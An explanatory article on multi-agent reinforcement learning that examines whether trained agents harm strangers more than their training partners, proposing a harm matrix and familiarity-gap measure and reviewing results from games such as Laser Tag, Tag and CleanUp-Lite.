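# Do trained agents harm strangers more than the partners they trained with?

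## What are familiar partners and strangers for a trained agent?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers use it to train game players, simulated drivers and small artificial societies that compete over food. Agents that train together adapt to one another, but researchers may later place them with agents they did not train with, which come from a different training run or exist only as test partners. In many of these environments, one agent can harm another, usually with a beam that temporarily removes its target from play. Researchers can therefore ask whether trained agents use the beam more on strangers than on the partners they trained with, and whether a difference should be called something like hostility. Both questions depend on what "partner" and "stranger" mean for such agents.

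### Learning alongside other learners

In reinforcement learning with a single learner, the agent repeatedly observes its environment and acts. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. An episode is one stretch of play from start to finish, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions, toward higher returns. If a trained agent fires on its neighbors, firing probably either raised its return during training or lowered it too little for training to remove the behavior.

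With several learners, the next state and everyone's reward depend on what all of them do at once. The standard textbook, by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact form for an agent *i* that learns independently, without any model of the others. From that agent's side, the probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after its own action *a<sub>i</sub>* is

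$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) \;\propto\; \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \prod_{j \neq i} \pi_j(a_j \mid s)$$

Here *T* is the game's own transition rule, *a<sub>−i</sub>* is the actions of all the other agents, and *π<sub>j</sub>* is the policy of agent *j*. The other agents' policies are part of the transition rule that agent *i* faces, just as the walls and physics are. Replacing one co-player with another therefore changes the agent's environment, even though the map stays the same.

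An agent's best policy depends on its co-players, so it shifts during training as they change. Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel (2026), in *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems*, illustrate this with Rock-Paper-Scissors. If agent A always plays Rock, agent B should always play Paper, but as A's policy shifts, so does B's best reply. Training therefore produces a policy fitted to an environment that included particular partners. Among strangers, the agent is outside those conditions, and its behavior may change for reasons that have little to do with who the strangers are.

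### Why two runs of one method can differ

A training run is one complete training process from one random starting point, which programmers set with a number called the seed. Albrecht and colleagues note that agents' initial policies are typically random and that a game may have more than one solution. Agents also explore by taking random actions to find out what works. Two runs of the same code with different seeds therefore gather different early experience. Each agent adapts to what its partners do, and they adapt to it in turn. If a game allows several workable ways of playing, chance events early in training can determine which one the agents settle on.

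Such a way of playing is a convention, meaning that it works only if the others follow it too, like driving on the left. *ConventionPlay* (2026) defines a convention as a feature of two agents' joint behavior that, once known, is enough for them to coordinate, and gives a shared language as its example. Two French speakers can coordinate, as can two English speakers, but a mixed pair will have trouble even if each is fluent in their own language.

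Agents trained from different seeds may still learn the same convention, so an experimenter who wants strangers that behave differently can't rely on changing the seed. In one *PopGen* (2026) task, agents converge on one of four landmarks. The experiment had five batches of four policies, each policy trained from a different seed. The policies in one batch covered all four landmarks, while those in another all settled on the western one. In a driving experiment in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), agents from five seeds succeeded about as often with partners from another seed as with partners from their own, so any divergence between seeds mattered little.

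### Three kinds of partner

A population is the set of agents trained together in one run. A familiar partner is an agent from the same population as the agent under test, and a stranger is any agent it never met in training. Some strangers come from an independently trained population, which learned the same game in a separate run, often with the same method and rewards. The others are bots that someone wrote or trained only to serve as test partners, often with a fixed style of play.

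Play among agents from one run is self-play, and play between agents from different runs is cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, describe the usual way to compare them in cooperative games. A square table lists the runs along both sides, and each cell holds the score that the pair achieves. The diagonal holds the self-play scores, and the other cells hold the cross-play scores. A large drop from the diagonal to the other cells means that the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training, which Wolski and colleagues regard as the typical result of standard methods. The table records reward, and its counterpart for harm is the familiarity gap, the rate of aggression toward strangers minus the rate toward familiar partners.

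Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained with different versions of the code are stranger to each other than agents that differ only in their seed. They used Other-Play, a training method that discourages arbitrary conventions, and compared 11 versions that differed in details such as network type and learning-rate schedule, with eight seeds for each. Partners from the same version but different seeds averaged 4.89 points together, and partners from different versions averaged 4.85. A new seed was as good a stand-in for an outsider as a new implementation, at least in one cooperative game and with a method built to make strangers compatible. Agents that learned by a different method, or for different rewards, could be much less familiar.

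"Familiar" is also a loose term. Maisonhaute and colleagues, following the textbook, separate self-play among agents that share only a learning algorithm from self-play among copies of one policy. The distinction matters in Melting Pot, a widely used set of test environments. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) let each trained agent fill at most one seat per episode during training, so no agent ever met its own copy. At test time they drew agents with replacement, so copies could meet. If five other seats are filled from a population of eight interchangeable agents, the chance that a given agent meets at least one copy of itself is 1 − (7/8)<sup>5</sup>, or about 49 percent. The copy counts as a familiar partner even though the agent has never played with one. Two copies may also get in each other's way more than two different agents would, for instance by heading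 for the same food.

### The beam and how to count it

Most of these environments are grid worlds, which are flat maps of squares on which players step, turn and act. Many later ones are modeled on Gathering, which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*. Two players collect apples, each worth a reward of 1, and each apple grows back after a set delay. A player can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits tag the target, which then disappears from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no reward, and its only use is to leave the shooter alone with the apples while the rival is away.

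Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of beam actions divided by the time both players were in the game, which excludes periods when there is nobody to shoot. If a player fires 30 times in a 1,000-step episode and at least one player is out of the game for 400 steps, the beam-use rate is 30/600, or 0.05 per step. Dividing by the whole episode would give 0.03. Because the rate includes misses, a player with poor aim can score as more aggressive than an accurate one who does more damage, which is a reason to count successful hits separately.

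After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often where apples were scarcer or where a tag removed the rival for longer. Agents with larger neural networks also fired more, which Leibo and colleagues attribute to hitting a moving rival being harder to learn than picking apples. So the beam-use rate depends on what the agent can gain by firing and how well it can aim, even before considering who the target is.

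Those rates come from agents that learned alongside each other. Leibo and colleagues also matched agents from harsh environments against agents from rich ones, but they used those matches to estimate payoffs. Each player saw itself in blue and its opponent in red, whichever agent the opponent was, so it could tell a stranger from a familiar partner only by how the opponent moved.

Players can use the same kind of beam for other purposes. In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the Melting Pot games, sixteen players plant and eat berries, which ripen faster if most of the field is one color. One hit from the beam freezes a player for 25 steps and leaves a visible mark. If the player is hit again within 50 steps, it is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points of reward. Agapiou and colleagues point out that players could use the beam to compete for berries or to punish each other. Shooting a newcomer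 who plants the wrong color may be closer to enforcing a rule than to robbery, but a count of beam actions doesn't distinguish the two.

### Mixing populations: the Melting Pot protocol

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) presents Melting Pot, a test of how agents cope with unfamiliar players. The substrate is the physical part of a game, meaning its map, objects and rules, and agents may train on it without limit. For the test, the experimenters fill some player slots with focal players, drawn from the population being tested, and the rest with background players, which are bots that the focal population has never met. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario. The players do not learn during the test.

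In resident mode, the focal players outnumber the background players, so a few strangers join agents that are familiar with each other. In visitor mode, the background players are the majority and the focal players are the newcomers. Another mode, universalization, uses no bots and fills every seat with copies of a single policy to test what happens if everyone behaves alike.

The main score is the focal per-capita return, the average return of the focal players alone:

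$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) \;=\; \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \; \mathbb{E}\left[ R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) \right]$$

*N* is the number of players on substrate *M*, and *m* is the number of focal players among them. The marker *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if seat *i* holds a focal player and 0 if it holds a bot, so the sum excludes the bots' returns. *R<sub>i</sub>* is the return of player *i* when all players follow the policies **π**. The expectation averages over policies drawn at random from the focal population *f* for the focal seats and from the background population *g* for the others. If four focal players collect 10, 12, 8 and 6, the score is 9, regardless of what the bots collect.

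That last property limits how well the score measures harm. In one visitor-mode scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, four focal players join twelve bots. A bot loses 10 points when a focal player hits it twice, but the focal score changes only if the shooting affects how many berries the focal players eat or how often others shoot at them. Leibo and colleagues suggest a secondary measure, the per-capita return of the background players, to show whether the newcomers leave them worse off. This measures harm more directly, although a bot also loses out when someone else reaches the berries first. Each focal player in that scenario has three familiar co-players and twelve strangers, so 80 percent of its shots would go to strangers even if it picked targets at random.

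### Favoritism and hostility

Suppose an agent does turn out to attack strangers more. That could mean that it spares its own group or that it singles out outsiders, and telling these apart takes a third number: the rate of attack on a neutral party. In-group favoritism is treating one's own group better than the neutral baseline. Out-group hostility is treating outsiders worse than that baseline. Here are two invented agents, with attacks per 100 steps:

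| | Own group | Neutral party | Outsiders | Favoritism | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Agent B | 5 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 3 |

Both agents attack outsiders three times more per 100 steps than they attack their own group. Only the middle column shows how the agents differ. Agent A attacks its own group less and treats everyone else alike, while Agent B attacks outsiders more than it attacks anyone else.

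The design comes from experiments on people. Abbink and Harris (2019), in *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups*, asked Thai students to divide 15,000 baht, about $500, among themselves, supporters of two rival political movements, and people who backed neither. Compared with what they gave the neutrals, about half of the partisans gave the rival camp less, and well over half gave their own camp more. When the groups were only labeled A and B, more than half of the participants still favored their own, but only 5 to 8 percent gave the other group less than the neutral one. This suggests that a label is enough to produce favoritism, while hostility needs a real conflict. A meta-analysis by Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014), *In-group favoritism in cooperation*, also attributed discrimination in cooperative decisions to favoritism rather than ill-treatment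 of outsiders.

Trained agents might harm familiar partners more than strangers. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) had people from 51 countries spend money to seize an opponent's funds or to protect their own. Participants spent more on attack when the opponent was a compatriot than when the opponent was a foreigner or someone of unknown nationality. In a follow-up, British participants on average trusted compatriots more than foreigners in one game and attacked them more in another, but the two tendencies were unrelated across individuals. Cooperation within a group is therefore poor evidence about aggression within it, so studies of agents also need to measure attacks directly.

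Reinforcement learning has no ready equivalent of the Thai neutrals. Every agent from outside the training run is equally unknown to the agent under test, so an experimenter has to construct the neutral party. A bot could play that role, but its style of play would matter, because the agent may treat a passive bot differently from one that shoots back.

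## How can harm to strangers be measured fairly?

To measure harm to strangers fairly, agents from every training run have to serve as both attackers and targets, with partners from their own run and from all the others. If a trained agent were tested with only one familiar partner and one stranger, it could hit the stranger more often just because the stranger moves slowly and everyone hits it, or because the familiar partner is unusually good at dodging.

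### The harm matrix

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) presents an early version of the run-by-run reward table for games including Laser Tag. Each entry is the sum of the two players' rewards, averaged over 100 episodes, so it doesn't show what each player did to the other.

A harm matrix records who harms whom. The entry *H*(*i*, *j*) is the aggression rate of agents from run *i* toward agents from run *j*, so *H*(A, B) and *H*(B, A) are separate cells, even though the same episodes can supply both. As in the reward table, familiar partners are on the diagonal and strangers are everywhere else. If the two seats in a game differ, for instance because one starts nearer the food, each cell should average over both seatings. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel,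 Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) does this for rewards.

With *n* runs, the familiarity gap is the mean of the off-diagonal cells minus the mean of the diagonal:

$$G \;=\; \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} H(i,j) \;-\; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} H(i,i)$$

Wolski and colleagues calculate the same two averages for rewards but subtract them in the opposite order, because a lower reward with strangers indicates a problem.

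### What cancels and what remains

A simple model splits each cell into parts:

$$H(i,j) \;=\; m + a_i + t_j + s \cdot [\,i \neq j\,] + e_{ij}$$

Here *m* is a base rate, *a<sub>i</sub>* is how aggressive run *i* is toward everyone, and *t<sub>j</sub>* is run *j*'s hittability, or how much everyone tends to hit it. The bracket equals 1 for strangers and 0 for familiar partners, so *s* is the extra aggression that goes with being strangers. The last term, *e<sub>ij</sub>*, combines effects specific to that pair of runs with measurement noise.

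Statisticians use nearly the same model for other data on pairs. Hoff (2018), in *Additive and multiplicative effects network models*, applies it to trade, with one effect for the exporting country and another for the importing one. The closest match comes from ecology, where researchers move populations between sites to find out whether they do best at home. Blanquart, Kaltz and colleagues (2013), in *A practical guide to measuring local adaptation*, model a population's fitness at a site with a population effect, a site effect and a bonus for being at home. For harm, the attacker corresponds to the population and the target to the site.

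In a full matrix, each run is the attacker in *n* − 1 of the *n*(*n* − 1) off-diagonal cells and in one of the *n* diagonal cells. It therefore has a weight of 1/*n* in both means, and the same holds for its role as target. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the base rate, the average aggressiveness and the average hittability:

$$G \;=\; (m + \bar{a} + \bar{t} + s) - (m + \bar{a} + \bar{t}) \;=\; s$$

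apart from what is left of the pair terms. Here is an invented example with three runs, in hits per 1,000 steps:

| Attacker | Hits A | Hits B | Hits C | Mean toward strangers | Strangers minus own run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **2** | 6 | 10 | 8 | +6 |
| B | 5 | **9** | 13 | 9 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 7 | **11** | 5 | −6 |

Averaged across A, B and C, agents hit strangers as often as they hit their own partners. The diagonal averages (2 + 9 + 11)/3 = 7.33 hits per 1,000 steps, and the other cells average (6 + 10 + 5 + 13 + 3 + 7)/6 = 7.33. Testing only A would suggest that it is hostile to strangers, since it hits them four times as often as its own partners, and testing only C would suggest that it favors strangers. Both results would mislead because some targets are easier to hit than others. Every attacker hits B four more times per 1,000 steps than it hits A, and C four more times than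 B. Agents from A trained with the hardest targets to hit, and agents from C trained with the easiest.

If we add 2 to every off-diagonal cell, all three runs really do hit strangers more, and the gap correctly becomes 2. But the differences for the single runs become +8, +2 and −4, so C still seems to favor strangers.

Blanquart and colleagues call the single-row comparison "home versus away" and show that it mixes adaptation with the quality of the home site. They repeatedly drew eight populations from a simulated set of 100 in which adaptation to the home site was real. A test of the overall contrast, with population and site effects in the model, detected the adaptation in 80 percent of draws. A test based on the home-versus-away differences detected it in only 9 percent, because large differences between sites obscured it. Large differences in hittability could hide a real familiarity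 gap in the same way.

The cancellation assumes that the effects add, but for rates of fire they may multiply. Suppose run B is three times as aggressive as run A and also three times as easy to hit, perhaps because it moves in close to shoot. A then hits A once and B three times per 1,000 steps, while B hits A three times and B nine times. The diagonal cells average 5 and the others average 3, which gives a gap of −2 even though neither run treats strangers differently. This happens whenever the two effects multiply and more aggressive runs tend to be easier to hit. Hoff found such a link in the trade data, where big exporters were usually big importers too.

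Taking logarithms turns multiplication back into addition, which removes the false gap. Cells with no hits have no logarithm, so a regression designed for counts, such as Poisson regression, is safer. Lanctot and colleagues report their reward gap as a share of the diagonal mean, but that works badly for harm if familiar partners hardly ever hit each other. For example, a rise from 0.1 to 1.1 hits per 1,000 steps is an increase of 1,000 percent but only one more hit.

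### Why bots don't fit

Suppose the experimenter adds a bot to the example, and A, B and C hit it 12, 15 and 13 times per 1,000 steps. The average is 13.33, which is 6 above the rate between familiar partners. In the model, the mean of the bot's column is

$$m + \bar{a} + t_{\text{bot}} + s$$

The bot is a stranger to every attacker, so the data can't separate how easy it is to hit from the extra hits it draws as a stranger. Its 6 extra hits could all come from being easier to hit than the average trained agent, or all from being a stranger. It could also be harder to hit than average, which would lower its count by 2, and draw 8 extra hits as a stranger. All three explanations fit the data equally well. More episodes or more tested runs would measure the total more precisely but wouldn't separate the two effects. Adding more bots would average out differences between individual bots, but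 bots as a class may still be easier to hit than trained agents.

*A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) contrasts the pairings in a round robin, where everyone meets everyone, with those in a block design, which splits individuals into two sets. A study can relate how an individual treats others to how others treat it only if that individual appears in both roles. Pairing agents across all trained runs gives a round robin, while testing agents against bots is a block design.

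Part of the problem is that the bots are only targets, but the sites in the ecological experiments never act either. Ecologists can separate a site's quality from the home bonus because each site has its own population. An experimenter could copy this by training each run alongside a different bot and then testing every run against every bot. Each bot's column would then contain one familiar attacker, and how easy the bot is to hit would cancel as before. Melting Pot rules this out by design, because Agapiou and colleagues use bots that the tested agents have never met. Its scenarios can show that agents hit a certain bot often, but not how much of that is due to the bot being a stranger.

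### Shots, hits and opportunities

The choice of what to count can create a gap or hide one. Suppose an agent fires 20 shots per 1,000 steps at either kind of partner, but 30 percent of its shots hit familiar partners and 50 percent hit strangers. It then hits familiar partners 6 times and strangers 10 times, even though it shoots at both equally often. Familiar partners may have learned during training to dodge this particular attacker. The full matrix corrects only for how easy a target is for everyone to hit, so a skill that works only against one's own partners still lowers the diagonal and ends up in *s*. Comparing attempts with hits can reveal this effect.

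A third option is to count removals, but these also depend on the game's rules. One hit removes a player in HarvestPatch, an apple-gathering game, but Capture the Flag requires three (McKee, Leibo and colleagues, 2022, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*). In Capture the Flag, an agent that spreads its hits over several targets can land many without removing anyone.

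Counts of attempts also include random shots. The Gathering agents that Leibo and colleagues trained still took a random action on 10 percent of steps at the end of training, and one of their eight actions was firing the beam. If a tester keeps that setting, the agents will fire about 12.5 random shots per 1,000 steps. Rates of 2 and 6 deliberate shots per 1,000 steps would then become 14.5 and 18.5. The gap would still be 4, but the higher rate would be only about a quarter above the lower one instead of three times as high.

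Forkel and colleagues discuss the opposite setting, in which the agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that would otherwise fire 30 percent of the time in some situation would never fire in it if another action were more likely. Either setting is defensible if every cell uses the same one.

The measured rate of harm also depends on what the number of hits is divided by. Leibo and colleagues divide by the time both players are in the game, but the players may be far apart for much of that time. Suppose an agent hits strangers 8 times and familiar partners 4 times per 1,000 steps. If strangers are within range for 400 of those steps and familiar partners for 200, the agent hits both at the same rate when they are within range, 20 times per 1,000 steps. The agent may have learned to split the map with its partners, while strangers keep wandering into its half.

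Dividing hits by time within range can hide the extra harm an agent does by chasing strangers across the map, because chasing also increases its time near them. The rate per step in play measures how much harm strangers suffer, and the rate per step within range measures how readily the agent fires once it has the chance. A study needs both, along with a record of which player closed the distance. For either rate, it is better to add up all the hits and all the time in a cell before dividing, because averaging the rates of separate episodes would give an episode in which the players met for ten steps as much weight as one in which they met for 900.

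### Frozen or still learning

If agents keep learning during the test, strangers gradually become familiar partners, and a cell's value depends on how long the test has been running. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) distinguish zero-shot coordination, where agents meet with fixed policies, from ad hoc teamwork, where an agent typically has to learn about its new teammates while working with them. The familiarity gap should be measured with fixed policies, since it compares partners that an agent knows from training with partners that it doesn't. A study of learning agents can measure how fast the gap closes, but it needs a fresh copy of each agent for every pairing so that one test doesn't affect the next.

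A frozen agent can still adjust within an episode if its network has a memory that carries information from one step to the next, as many do, including those of Lanctot and colleagues. It may treat everyone alike at first and start shooting only after a partner has behaved oddly or shot first. The tester should therefore clear the memory between episodes and report aggression separately for early and late steps. A gap in aggression in the first few steps, before the players have seen each other do anything, would have to come from appearance or starting position.

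### Groups that mix partners and strangers

With more than two players, one cell of the table no longer describes a whole game. Lanctot and colleagues extend their table to any number of players by listing every combination of runs across the seats. Four players and five runs give 5<sup>4</sup> = 625 combinations. All the players come from one run in five of these, and the other 620 count as off-diagonal. In 300 of those 620, the fourth player has at least one partner from its own run. A mean over all 620 would therefore mix harm to familiar partners with harm to strangers, so harm has to be sorted by pair, with a record of who hit whom and how long the two were in play together. When a shot misses in a crowd, its target is uncertain, so counting attempts requires a rule fixed in advance, such as assigning each miss to the nearest player in the line of fire.

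McKee and colleagues used simpler groups. In HarvestPatch, they placed one agent from population A with five from population B and reported only the reward of the agent from A. The same groups could fill in more of a harm matrix, because the newcomer meets five strangers while each of the others meets four familiar partners and one stranger in the same episode. Swapping the populations would put every run in both roles, newcomer and host, which the cancellation requires.

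Testing strangers and familiar partners in the same group avoids an error that separate tests can make. If strangers eat too many apples, food runs short and agents may start shooting everyone. Comparing an all-familiar group with a mixed one would count that shooting as harm caused by strangers, whereas a comparison within the mixed group would not. The drawback of a mixed group is that agents may shoot a newcomer instead of a familiar partner, which would widen the difference between them even if the total amount of shooting stayed the same. Running both kinds of group would show whether aggression has risen or has only moved to a new target.

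### Counting runs instead of episodes

Ten training runs tested for 100 episodes in each of 100 cells produce 10,000 episodes, but only ten independent training results. Running more episodes gives a more precise measurement of those ten runs but doesn't show what an eleventh would do. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) pairs ten seeds of each method with ten of another in a LaserTag game and computes standard errors over the ten seeds. Similarly, Blanquart and colleagues argue that the home effect in organisms must be tested against the leftover variation between pairs of populations and sites, because the population is the unit of replication.

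The cells aren't independent either, since every cell in a row shares an attacker and every cell in a column shares a target. *H*(A, B) and *H*(B, A) can also rise together if agents shoot back. Hoff shows how much this can matter using data on exports among 30 countries. A model that treated every pair as independent estimated the effect of an exporter's political system at 0.015 with a standard error of 0.004, which looks conclusive. A model with exporter and importer effects gave the same estimate with a standard error of 0.016, which is no evidence of an effect. The standard error for distance, which is a property of the pair, grew only from 0.004 to 0.005. Being strangers is also a property of the pair, so treating cells as independent may be a less serious mistake when measuring the familiarity gap than when claiming that one sort of run is more aggressive than another.

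One remedy is to pair each run with only one other run, as Wolski and colleagues do for average cross-play, following Forkel and colleagues. For harm, 20 runs would form ten pairs. Each pair gives a two-by-two matrix and one gap, in which aggressiveness and hittability cancel, and the ten gaps can then go into an ordinary *t*-test. Blanquart and colleagues also considered this design and found it more powerful in some cases. They still prefer fitting the whole model, because it also estimates how much the populations and sites differ. For a full matrix of *n* runs, that model leaves *n*<sup>2</sup> − 2*n* degrees of freedom for judging the gap, which is none with two runs, three with three runs and 80 with ten.

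Blanquart and colleagues found that a matrix needs only about twice as many away cells as home cells, and that adding populations helps more than filling in the rest. With 20 runs, that means 60 cells instead of 400. If the runs are arranged in a circle and each attacks itself and the next two, every run is still attacker and target equally often. For agents, training usually takes the most computing time. Wolski and colleagues needed up to nine hours on a graphics processor to train one seed.

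Too few runs can also give a misleading average. Wolski and colleagues found that cross-play scores tended to cluster around several values, some of which a small sample can miss. In one of their versions, three of eight seeds were noticeably weaker than the rest, and at least one of those three would be in 18 of the 28 possible pairings. In a harm matrix, a mean gap of 2 might come from half the pairs having no gap and half having a gap of 4, so a study should publish the cells as well as the mean.

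Dropping weak runs can itself bias the comparison. Wolski and colleagues discarded 11 of their 22 versions because agents scored too little in self-play, which is reasonable when the question is whether competent agents can cooperate. But in a game where being shot reduces reward, the same filter would tend to discard runs whose members shoot each other. That lowers the diagonal (harm between training partners) in the remaining runs and can produce a familiarity gap by selection alone. A safer filter would test each agent's competence alone, for example by counting the apples it collects.

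## What happens when independently trained agents meet?

There appears to be no published harm matrix, nor any study that compares how often frozen agents tag strangers and familiar partners. Researchers mostly run cross-play to measure how well agents score, so they publish returns. In a few games, though, agents score by hitting someone, so their returns also count hits. Results from those games suggest that agents hit strangers less than they hit the partners they trained with, probably because they are worse at hitting strangers. An experiment that counted zaps directly found more of them with a different kind of partner, but that partner was learning alongside the agent throughout.

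### Laser Tag

Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Laser Tag, a small grid world with walls. Each agent sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind, and its beam has no maximum range. Hitting a player twice with the beam tags them, which earns the shooter one point and sends the target to a starting position. The target loses no points and tags are the only way to score, so the two players' returns add up to the total number of tags. Tagged players return immediately, so both players are active for all 1,000 steps of an episode.

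Lanctot and colleagues call their run-by-run table of returns a joint policy correlation matrix. These are the average numbers of tags per episode on three maps:

| Map | Familiar partners | Strangers | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| small2 | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34% |
| small3 | 23.06 | 9.06 | 61% |
| small4 | 20.15 | 5.71 | 72% |

On small4, the largest map, a player tagged a familiar partner about once every 100 steps and a stranger about once every 350. Halving the totals gives per-player familiarity gaps of −5.2, −7.0 and −7.2 tags per 1,000 steps. Every run supplied both attackers and targets, so one run with unusually easy targets can't explain the drop. A false gap can still arise if players from more aggressive runs are also easier to hit, but only very large differences between runs would produce a 72 percent drop.

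The claim that agents harm strangers less is an inference from these scores, since Lanctot and colleagues don't discuss harm. They present the drop as overfitting, meaning that each agent has learned a policy that works well with its own partner but badly with anyone else. They also misstate the loss on small3 as 0.625 of the familiar score. The two averages they print for that map give 0.607, though the difference is too small to matter here.

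The agents kept their general competence when paired with strangers. In a version of Gathering without a beam, pairs from different runs collected 146.89 apples per episode, against 147.34 for pairs from the same run. In Pathfind, where both players score once both have reached their destinations, pairs from different runs totaled 106.32, against 108.73 for pairs from the same run. Playing with a stranger made a large difference only where a player had to find and hit the other player to score.

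The drop also grew with the size of the map. On small2 each player can see almost everything, but on larger maps players often have to act without seeing their opponents. An agent that has learned its partner's usual routes can wait in the right corridor, but the same guess may fail with a stranger. The scores aren't enough to confirm this explanation, because they don't measure how long the players spent within range of each other. If strangers met less often, agents may have been just as ready to fire at them as at their training partners.

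Dodging could have led to the opposite result. In Gathering, Leibo and colleagues found that agents fired less if they learned from a store of a million past steps instead of 100,000. They attribute this to extra experience of a rival helping an agent evade the beam more than aim it. By that reasoning, strangers should be easier to hit than familiar partners, since they haven't practiced dodging this attacker. The rules may account for the difference. A tagged player in Gathering sits out while its rival eats the apples, but a tagged player in Laser Tag only changes position, so it has much less reason to learn to dodge. Two Laser Tag agents can both score well by staying close and tagging each other.

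Lanctot and colleagues treat Laser Tag as a coordination game. Their appendix links to videos of familiar partners, labelled "coordination", and of strangers, labelled "miscoordination". The agents in these videos were trained with a different algorithm. The appendix doesn't describe what the players are doing, so the idea that they trade tags remains a guess.

The scores also don't measure how often agents fired. An agent that fired at strangers twice as often as at familiar partners, but with a sixth of the accuracy, would tag strangers a third as often. That is close to what happened on the two larger maps. An agent that rarely shot at strangers could get the same score. Fewer hits on strangers are therefore weak evidence of restraint toward them.

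### Training against mixtures of partners

Lanctot and colleagues also tried to reduce the overfitting by training agents against a wider range of opponents. Their method, deep cognitive hierarchies, starts with an agent that acts at random. A level-1 agent learns to beat it, and each later agent learns against a mixture of policies from the levels below. The final agent is also a mixture of policies, so it can use different ones in different episodes.

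With ten levels, agents made 26.63, 23.45 and 15.90 tags per episode with strangers on the three maps. With familiar partners they made 28.20, 27.00 and 18.72. The familiarity gap was still negative on every map, but it had shrunk to between −0.8 and −1.8 tags per player. (The printed loss for small3 is wrong here too: 0.082, where the averages give 0.131.)

This is a success for someone who wants robust agents, but if tags count as harm, it also means more harm to strangers. Agents tagged strangers a third more often on small2 and more than two and a half times as often on the other two maps. Their tags on familiar partners changed by only 7 to 17 percent, and fell on two of the three maps. The training mostly extended to strangers the aggression that agents already showed toward their own partners.

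This supports the explanation based on skill. A tag was worth one point under both methods, but the second method had agents practice against a wider range of opponents. If the first agents had been sparing strangers, it isn't obvious why more varied practice would have ended that.

A little variety produced most of the improvement. On small4, the drop in tags with strangers shrank from 72 percent to 25 percent with three levels, 16 percent with five and 15 percent with ten. Part of the improvement on the other maps may come from the finished player being a mixture of policies, which makes even a familiar partner less predictable. When Lanctot and colleagues tested only the top-level policy, the drop was larger than for the full mixture, at 15 percent on small2 and 27 percent on small3.

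A later experiment found a similar benefit from varied training. In *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, agents trained for about a billion steps and then played LaserTag on 13 maps they had never seen. Agents trained with MAESTRO, the method that varied both the maps and the opponents, earned the highest returns against agents trained with the other methods. The published results only compare returns between methods, so they can't show whether MAESTRO's agents tagged strangers more than they tagged each other.

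### An unfamiliar runner

Hits on an unfamiliar target also fell in Tag, a game that penalizes being hit. Two chasers pursue one runner around obstacles. According to *Provably Convergent Actor-Critic for MARL through Risk-aversion* (2026), which uses the same environment, the chasers earn 10 points for each hit and the runner loses 10. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026), Qu, Zhang and colleagues scaled the chasers' reward to one point per hit, so their return is again a count of hits.

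They first trained runners separately, then froze one runner and trained chasers against it, with 30 runs for each of two learning methods. To test the chasers, they paired those from all 60 runs with each other for 100 episodes per pair, first against the runner from training and then against one the chasers had never met.

One of the methods was independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately using proximal policy optimization, a widely used algorithm. Chasers trained this way often caught the familiar runner, but Qu and colleagues report that the chasers' performance "degrades drastically" against the new one. The chasers may have learned to intercept a runner that moves the way the familiar one does.

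The new runner could also have been better at escaping from any chaser. Because no chasers had trained against it, the experiment can't fully separate the two explanations, and the same is true of a bot that only serves as a target.

The second learning method, which Qu and colleagues call strategically risk-averse policy optimization, offers a partial check on why the first group's performance declined. During training, each agent plays alongside an adversary that takes its partner's place. The adversary tries to lower the agent's return but is penalized for straying from the way the real partner plays, so the agent learns not to rely too heavily on its partner. Chasers trained this way did slightly worse in training but held up much better when either the runner or their teammate changed. A runner that was simply much harder to catch should have lowered their score too, so overfitting is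 the more likely reason for the first group's decline.

How often the chasers hit the runner also depended on whether they had trained together. With independent PPO, one chaser often did most of the chasing while the other hung back. When the experimenters paired two chasers that both hung back, the pair caught few runners, even though each had done well with its own partner. So in a game with several players, a low rate of attack on outsiders may only mean that the attackers' conventions clash.

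### Counting harmful acts

Cross-play studies usually report points and rarely count harmful acts. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) does include such a count, for a cooperative game in which an agent can ruin the score by leaving the arena and ending the episode. It reports the share of episodes that end early when an agent plays with those trained before it. But the training method rewards each new agent for scoring badly with the earlier ones, so a high share shows that agents can learn to sabotage others when rewarded for it, not that they do so by default.

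*Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed counts of zaps. Its game, CleanUp-Lite, has two players on a four-by-five grid, with an orchard in one column and a river in another. Each apple is worth one point, and apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier. Cleaning the river earns no points. A player can also zap the other if it is within two squares, and the zapped player then cannot act for five rounds.

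Morri and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate without sharing rewards. Their agent estimates its own future reward with a function *Q*, and adds a guess at how well its partner will do:

$$V \;=\; Q(s, x, y) \;+\; w \, Q(s, \hat{y}, x)$$

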